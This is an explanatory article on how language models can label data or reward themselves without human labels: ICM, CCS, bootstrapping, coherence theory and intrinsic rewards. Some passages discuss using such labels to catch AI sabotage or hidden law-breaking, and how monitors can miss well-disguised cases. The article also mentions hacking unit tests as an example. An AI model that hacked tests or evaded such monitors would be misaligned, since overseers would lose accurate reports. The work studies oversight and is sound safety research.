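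The number $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. With the published settings, the algorithm keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the start, but only 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Accepting such changes early helps it escape a bad set of starting labels. Repairing the labels before scoring them also matters, because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones, and the algorithm would often reject the new label if it didn't first try changing the others.

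When the search ends, developers can fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

### A worked example with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

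Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the job. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities, with $\alpha = 50$. The formula for $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $\alpha\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
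|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The third row scores badly because its labels favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so neither pair helps the model predict the other's label. The first two rows each apply one rule to both pairs. The model's existing understanding of the word "harmless" makes the first row more probable, which settles the direction that CCS left open.

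With these numbers, the useless labelling in the last row has the best score, because a penalty of 4 is small next to the weight on predictability. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. The repair step solves the problem here by changing one label in each contradictory pair.

### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested the method on pretrained Llama 3.1 models. In TruthfulQA, the models judge whether answers to questions about common misconceptions are true. In the task based on GSM8K, they check solutions to school maths problems, and in Alpaca, they judge which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on labels from different sources, with the accuracy of the best CCS probe in the last column for comparison.

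| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

The reference labels are golden labels, meaning labels taken as correct, except on Alpaca. Alpaca's training labels came from one person per pair, while its test labels were the majority view of four people. On Alpaca, training on its own labels led the model to match the majority view slightly more often than training on labels from individual people did. People often disagree on this task, which helps explain the low scores. The gender task is the one with pairs of blog posts, on which the human annotators scored only 60%.

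The results looked so good that the researchers suspected a mistake. They reran the experiments using a file with the labels deleted, and one researcher reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training an assistant on the model's own labels

The same group then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by judging the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". These examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers replaced prompting with fine-tuning. They split the pairs into groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and used this copy to relabel the group it hadn't seen. Where two labels contradicted, they kept the one with higher confidence and changed the other. Then they repeated the process.

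Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on these labels to train an assistant by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built from the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they show agreement with the company's existing standard and don't directly measure what users would prefer.

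*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of an earlier version of the study, reports a stronger result, in which a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart, as judged by another Claude preference model. Tests of the reward models suggest why this advantage disappeared with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM, using 5,000 unlabelled pairs, beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but fell behind for Sonnet. The difference came largely from two hard test sets, one of chat questions and one of maths. Most reward models scored close to chance on these, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

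ICM looks like the better choice for a developer who can afford only a few hundred expert judgements. The comparison gives less reason to hope that self-written labels will do better against human labels as models improve, since the stronger model got more out of good human labels. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to come out ahead once models are far better than people at the task, because the human labels would then be poor. The comparison covers only two models, which is too few to show which trend will dominate.

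Reward models that have already had post-training can also improve by training on their own labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models judge each pair of answers eight times and combined the vote with the labels from earlier rounds of training. If the two cancelled out, the pair earned no reward. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% when the same kind of training used human-annotated labels. Qwen3's earlier post-training probably gave the models some of this judgement, so the result is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

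### What does the work

To test whether the fine-tuned models simply tolerated wrong labels, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels as examples, so the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Starting the search with all the labels wrong lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. The ban on contradictions was essential for Alpaca, because without it the search nearly always gave every pair the same label. The ban made much less difference on TruthfulQA.

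Much simpler methods come close to the same results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the components of ICM separately on the same data sets. They measured how much each component closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labelled examples.

Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model the kind of question and how to answer it. A base model often fails to pick this up without examples. The original prompts made it harder by ending in a space, after which a Llama model tends to predict a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, it continued with a distance from Spain. The poor scores for ordinary prompting in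 the ICM paper are therefore partly due to the prompt format, and the same may be true of Alizadeh and colleagues' moral tests, which had no comparison with random labels.

The best simple method combined bootstrapping with a step that removes contradictions after each round. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples and then sees its own answers in the prompt when it labels more. The combined method closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. It was also much faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the larger Llama on four high-end processors, because each new label requires another check of all the existing ones. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

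None of these methods optimises mutual predictability directly, which suggests that ICM's compute-intensive search may not be needed on such tasks. Predictability may still matter, because a model that labels new examples after seeing its own earlier answers will tend to produce labels that predict one another.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ICM got its TruthfulQA score using a consistency rule derived from the answer key. The rule required two answers to get the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. For instance, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. All three are wrong, so under the rule a model that knows this about one of them can also label the other two correctly. Removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately, so the leak from the answer key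 probably explains only part of the 90.9%.

The simple methods stopped helping when there was more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of roughly 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points. Self-written labels usually didn't improve it, and some models collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think a long training run on correct labels teaches the model new things, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM with this much data, but their explanation fits the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, where thousands of human labels helped most on the hardest questions.

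A simple form of unsupervised elicitation also did poorly in a test with a different pair of models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small, weak model supervised a stronger one with 4 billion parameters. Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods, including unsupervised elicitation. The best recovered only 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. A team of Claude agents then found a method that recovered 97%. It brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, so high scores on one model and data set evidently don't reliably predict results on others.

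The standard tests are also easy in ways that real tasks may not be. They have roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, every question has a definite answer, and no other feature of the text stands out more than whether it is true. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques under more realistic conditions and found none that worked reliably.

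### Labels for the values of particular groups

Helpfulness is a fairly general standard, but many questions about values have different answers in different places. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label examples for one group at a time. For example, a base model might label survey questions as people in Turkey would answer them, on the assumption that their views on some issues help predict their views on others. The researchers put the labelled questions in a chat model's prompt and asked it to predict the group's answers to new ones.

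With the larger Llama, ICM's labels worked about as well as the real survey answers. For opinions in 13 countries, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real answers. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. On a test of which style of answer a user prefers, accuracy was 78.7% with ICM's labels and 79.2% with correct labels. Smaller models usually recovered only part of the benefit on the country questions. A 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four data sets.

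Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test after randomly altering ICM's labels to make the set less coherent while keeping the same share of correct answers. Accuracy on both surveys fell by roughly eight points, and on the country survey the altered labels worked no better than giving the model no examples. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result on different tasks. When a model learns from examples in a prompt, it seems to infer a pattern that explains them, and random errors make that pattern harder to find. By the same reasoning, systematic errors could mislead the model more than random ones.

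The averages hide large differences between countries. ICM's examples helped considerably for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to a lack of text from some populations in the pretraining data. For the three countries with the lowest scores, they then supplied the true survey answer to the one question on which ICM was least confident in each of four runs. When they reran the search with those answers fixed, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they supplied answers to randomly chosen questions. The original search had probably settled on labels that agreed with one another but described the wrong views, and one fixed answer was enough to rule them out, since a single answer per run could hardly teach a model much about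 Nigeria. The effect was smaller for Britain and Indonesia, and the other countries showed no significant change.

### Why labels that fit together might be right

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the missing supervision comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to them jointly. Mutual predictability is a similar measure, but it scores how well the model predicts each label from all the others, while coherence scores how well it predicts each answer from only the ones before it. Under certain conditions, bootstrapping approximately samples coherent sets of answers.

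In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, at 17.5% each, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the chips. A model asked only about burgers should prefer mustard, at 35%, to mayonnaise, at 30%. A model asked for the most probable *pair* of answers should choose mayonnaise twice. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one most likely to be entirely right, though each answer in it can be slightly less likely to be right than the best answer to that question alone, as happens here.

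A probable set of answers is also one that the model can describe briefly. At 30%, the mayonnaise pair takes about 1.7 bits to specify, while a pair at 17.5% takes 2.5. Statistical theory favours short descriptions because a simple rule that fits some known cases is less likely to have done so by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove that if $N$ randomly chosen answers have known correct labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on those answers differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

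$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\chi$ is the coherence, a negative number of bits. With 1,000 known labels and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 11 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 100. They also show that the best guarantee of this kind comes from measuring description length with the model that best approximates the process behind the true answers. In practice, they argue, that is a pretrained model.

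According to the theory, pretraining has already supplied the supervision and the search only draws it out of the model, which would explain the experimental results. However, the guarantee requires some correct labels. As $N$ approaches zero, the formula grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about answers that nobody has checked. For the case with no labels, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the method should succeed.

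### What people still supply

A person has to tell the model which concept to look for. In an online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, someone who had reproduced parts of the work gave much of the credit to the ban on contradictions and to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the task. When the same person had a model sort everyday moral dilemmas, it separated restraint and sticking to principles from boldness and taking risks out of duty. That division is coherent but doesn't establish which choice is right. Naming the concept is not always enough, since ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily picks out from the data. Wen and colleagues accept that the method gives limited control over a model's behaviour and still needs a human-written description of the task. They suggest using a constitution as the description and having the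 model label which answer follows it better.

People also choose the examples, collect several possible answers to each question, and write the rules for what counts as a contradiction. These rules need some thought because two different pieces of advice can both be right, unlike two different final answers to a maths problem.

Correct labels remain useful for noticing when the search has gone wrong. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, using settings that the original researchers had confirmed, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the model had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65% and then fell to 60%. Shrivastava and colleagues could see these peaks only because they had the correct labels, so a developer without them would not have known when to stop.

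## How do self-written labels go wrong when nobody can check them?

A search for labels that are consistent and easy to predict from one another can settle on the wrong concept. Suppose a model has to sort politicians' statements into true and false, and nobody knows the answers. If it sorts them by political leaning instead, the labels may still contain no contradictions, because a statement and its denial usually come from opposite political sides. The labels are also easy to predict from one another. The same is true of labels that follow the opinions of a particular newspaper. This is an identification problem, because many features of the data besides truth are also consistent and predictable.

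### Any feature can pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved an extreme version of this for CCS, which trains a probe to give confident and opposite verdicts on the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Take any property $h$ that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ for the "Yes" text and $p^- = 1 - h$ for the "No" text, its loss is

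$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible value. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign such a property to 1,000 questions, and each has a perfect score.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any list of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favoured low probabilities. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low loss whether the answers are right.

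The theorems don't show that training would find these probes, or that a simple probe could represent them. To see what happens in practice, the researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones until the words were added, when their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the model's internal activity varies most, separated the prompts by which word had been added. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some of them perfectly.

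Because real data rarely contain anything so odd, another version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could get the same result by checking which of the words "positive" and "negative" appeared twice, so the methods may not have been tracking her beliefs.

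In a subtler test, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA mostly still gave the correct topic.

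ICM also requires that the model be able to predict each label from the others, which Wen and colleagues present as an answer to this problem. This requirement rules out labels that follow no rule the model can recognise, but not labels that track political leaning or agreement with Alice, since those follow rules too. Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to outlast any particular method, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy much the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns, who helped develop CCS, had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many.

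Pretraining doesn't necessarily favour truth over a consistent error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of four sizes gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, mostly falling short of 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The result depends on the rule, since the correct solution got 56% under a different false rule. Models this small also have almost no knowledge of the world that could expose a false rule.

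### When the model has a different concept in mind

Wen and colleagues built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The correct label always favoured that poem, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than guessing, because unsupervised elicitation can't discover a private preference that nobody has described. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but mentioning the sun wasn't part of its concept of a good poem.

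Describing the intended feature might be enough to fix this for sun poems, but it often fails when another feature of the data is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this problem and two others that are likely to arise with real data: very uneven numbers of true and false examples, and questions with no right answer.

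The researchers used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods put examples in the prompt, including bootstrapping, which served as a substitute for ICM that needed less compute. Others, including CCS and PCA, trained probes. As in the original work on CCS, they used the answer key to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

To test the effect of salience, the team gave the smaller model pairs of solutions to school maths problems and asked which was correct. They then added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and putting the solution in the past or future tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The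 size of the loss probably depends on how salient each feature is to the model.

Features that were already in the data caused worse problems. One data set contained political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning, as intended. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than accuracy. For a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked which were sexually explicit, but the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

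### Rare cases and questions without answers

A developer looking for sabotage by an AI system will have thousands of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. This should cause trouble for CCS, which subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each one to cancel the effect of the word "Yes". If every claim in the data is correct, every "Yes" text is true, so the subtraction also removes the signal for truth.

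Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA performed significantly worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods performed as well as they did on balanced data, or better. The argument about averages predicts worse performance in both cases, so it must be incomplete.

The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands written by GPT-4o mini, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 with either Llama model. Scores were already low with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting features such as answer length. Even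 so, the task may have been too easy, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, and a method could have raised its score by recognising that model's writing.

For questions without answers, the team mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and political claims something in between. The researchers measured this as

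$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If both kinds of score have the same average and spread, the result is 50%. If the averages are the same but the maths scores have twice the standard deviation, it is 80%.

With the larger Llama, some methods did well at maths, scoring above 0.8 on the ranking measure, but none reached 60% relative confidence. Some had only learned to tell maths from politics, partly because the data set was artificial. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions and marked all the liberal ones correct. A developer who trained an assistant on such labels could give it firm political opinions that nobody had chosen.

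### Training on tasks that people can check

One way to tell a model which concept to use is to train it on correct labels for easy tasks and hope that it applies the same concept to hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes it from weak-to-strong generalization, in which people label the hard tasks, but unreliably.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured its success by

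$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms measure accuracy on hard questions, after training on easy labels, hard labels or no labels. If a model scores 50% with no labels, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy labels recover 80% of the gap. On science, maths and trivia questions, easy labels usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap for models with up to 70 billion parameters, sometimes with as few as ten examples in a prompt. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Easy labels could work better than hard ones if the hard ones contained twice as many errors, for example 20% instead of 10%.

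The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. For university science questions, examples written for 13-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap, and examples for 8-year-olds recovered 57%. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a much steeper decline. They used the results of thousands of models to rank the questions in six data sets by difficulty, divided each set into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Fine-tuning helped mostly at neighbouring levels. At distant levels, the models sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning.

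The two studies define difficulty differently, and Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between what people and models find hard. Questions that people find easy will therefore include some that are hard for models, which may help the training carry over. The study by Hase and colleagues is closer to the intended use, since developers would choose questions that people can check. The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues tested.

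Canavan and colleagues tried the approach on their own data by training a probe on claims that one number is larger than another. With the larger Llama, it was the best method for detecting malicious commands, scoring 0.87, because it never used the uneven training set. With the smaller Llama it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data. On questions about accuracy its output followed political leaning, and on questions about explicitness it followed toxicity. It was also overconfident about political claims.

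### Combining several predictors

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, truth may still be the second or tenth most salient, and an ensemble, which combines the scores of many predictors, could pick it up. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading directions found by PCA. In one version, they had the probes vote and gave each one a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise, so that opposite probes wouldn't cancel out.

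Another version weighted each probe by how well it did on the easy number claims. A probe that scored 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6. The researchers also trained a single probe using the CCS loss on the hard examples and correct labels on the easy ones.

Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods whose answers about political statements followed accuracy more than leaning. But they failed on the news comments, where only bootstrapping did better. No combination solved overconfidence, and the mixed probe was no more reliable than the rest. If most of the probes respond partly to political leaning, voting will strengthen that shared error.

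Other setups might do better than the ones tested. The tests didn't include ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, and the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. Current models are also far more capable than Llama 3.1. Greater capability doesn't obviously help with identification, though, since a more capable model can also better predict what Alice or a political party would say.

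### What can still reveal a failure

Researchers found every failure described so far because they had an answer key. Suppose a company without one uses unsupervised labels to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the labels follow how suspicious the behaviour looks, they will be consistent, predictable and often right, but they will miss the well-disguised cases that the company most wanted to find. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a fault could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe, and that good scores on standard tests would give false reassurance.

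Developers can hold back some easy cases with known answers and check the labels against them. This catches gross errors, such as labels that track the length of an answer. But if experts are right about all the easy cases, the check can't show whether the labels track the truth or what experts believe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that if nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can directly measure whether training on an easier one carried over to it.

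Another option is to compare the answers from several methods, prompts or random starting points. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. In the test with Alice and the companies, rerunning CCS would have shown that something was wrong, but not which half of the probes to trust. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion outright, the CCS probes no longer split into two groups, so rerunning CCS would not have revealed the problem.

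Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they should agree on 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict in every case, even though PCA doesn't use the rule that a claim and its denial can't both be true. Both methods use the same internal activity, so they can make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI systems to assess the safety of their successors, because ten studies that share one false assumption can look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

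Developers can also plant features, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend. They can add a random word or a professor's opinion to some examples and see whether the labels change. They don't need an answer key, because a random word should never affect whether a claim is true. This check would have exposed the problem in the film-review test, but it covers only the features that someone thought to plant.

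A more demanding test uses people with different levels of knowledge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed tasks that specialists can do but that neither the model nor an unaided non-specialist can. The non-specialists apply a method as if no answers existed, and the specialists' answers then show how well it worked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also taking hidden answers from research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. Both kinds of test are closer to real use than school maths, but they still depend on someone having found the answer. For questions that nobody can answer, Bowkis and colleagues think developers will need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalizes or a better way to judge the hard task itself.

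## Can a model reward itself, and does it stay safe when it does?

Once a model has labelled a data set, developers can look through the labels before they train on them. Reinforcement learning can remove that pause. The model answers a question, a formula turns its answers or its confidence into a score, and the score changes the model before the next question arrives. Researchers call such a score an intrinsic reward. It shifts whenever the model does, unlike a reward model that developers train beforehand on coherent self-written labels. (A model can also grade its own answers in writing, but that has more in common with feedback from another model.)

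### Votes and confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has produced large gains in maths and programming, but every problem needs a stored answer or a set of tests. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers replace these with intrinsic rewards, which measure either agreement between several answers or the model's confidence within one answer.

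Majority voting is the best-known reward for agreement. The model attempts a question $x$ several times, and an attempt $y_i$ earns a point if its final answer is the most common one:

$$r(x, y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \text{the most common of } \mathrm{ans}(y_1), \dots, \mathrm{ans}(y_N), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If eight attempts at a maths problem end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 40, the four attempts that reached 12 earn a point each. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits maths much better than essays.

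Self-certainty needs only one attempt. It measures how far the model's predictions are from a blind guess, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0. A model that gives one token 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.43, and a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each scores 2.08.

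Neither formula includes the right answer, so both rewards rely on the assumption that answers a model gives often or confidently tend to be correct.

### Sharpening

As in RLHF, training usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the rewards stay fixed, the best possible new model has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

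The update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the model answers 12 in 45% of its attempts, 15 in 30%, and something else in 25%. The most common answer, 12, earns a reward of 1, so the update multiplies its probability by $e^2$, or about 7.39, before dividing by $Z$.

| Answer | Before | After multiplying | After dividing by 3.88 |
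|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.45 | 3.33 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 8% |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |

If 12 is correct, the model's accuracy has risen from under 50% to 86%, but if 15 is correct, it has fallen from 30% to 8%. A second update of the same size would raise the majority answer's share of attempts to 98%, whether or not that answer is correct. In practice, one training step moves the model only part of the way, so 86% is an upper limit.

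He and colleagues show that repeated updates drive the probability of the original majority answer towards 100%, as long as it remains the majority answer and each update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to the other intrinsic rewards and call the shared effect sharpening. On a single problem, sharpening lets a model produce in one attempt the answer it could previously reach only by a vote among many attempts. This helps when the model's most common answer is right, but it can't teach the model an answer it hardly ever gives.

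The researchers also saw this on individual problems when they trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

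### Rise and collapse

Using a large set of about 17,000 maths problems, He and colleagues trained the same small model and tested it on three sets of competition questions. At first, majority voting improved accuracy as much as training on the correct answers, or slightly more. Accuracy then fell, even as the model's answers to the same problem increasingly agreed with one another.

The team varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A developer without correct answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training, because the reward from majority voting keeps rising even during the collapse. Wen and colleagues' label search had the same problem.

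The rewards fail in different ways because they have different shortcuts. One reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learns to give very short answers. When the reward is the model's average certainty over all tokens, the model can raise it by padding the answer with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty had no such obvious shortcut, and they declined more slowly.

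### Training on a few dozen problems

Collapse depends on the size of the data set. He et al. trained a model with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. The researchers suspect that a model trained on a few problems memorises its answers to them and otherwise changes little.

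This makes intrinsic rewards suitable for test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. Training this way on 40 competition problems raised accuracy, which did not fall back, and also improved accuracy on a different competition.

Another experiment used 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every vote rewarded a wrong answer, yet the model got better at the competition problems. It can't have learned this from the answers. One explanation, which He and colleagues take from another group, is that early training mostly teaches the expected answer format. The randomly labelled examples in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests probably helped in the same way. If format explains much of the early gain, that gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. The same team also found that training on six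 problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two others. But these were the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the test favoured this result.

### Which models benefit

The time to collapse varies greatly between models. A base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed within 40 steps of training with majority voting, while a small Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning was still stable at the end of its run. In their paper, He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test before expensive training. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. The paper says the test needs no correct answers, but it defines collapse as the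 point where the reward agrees with the true reward less than 1% of the time, and measuring that requires an answer key.

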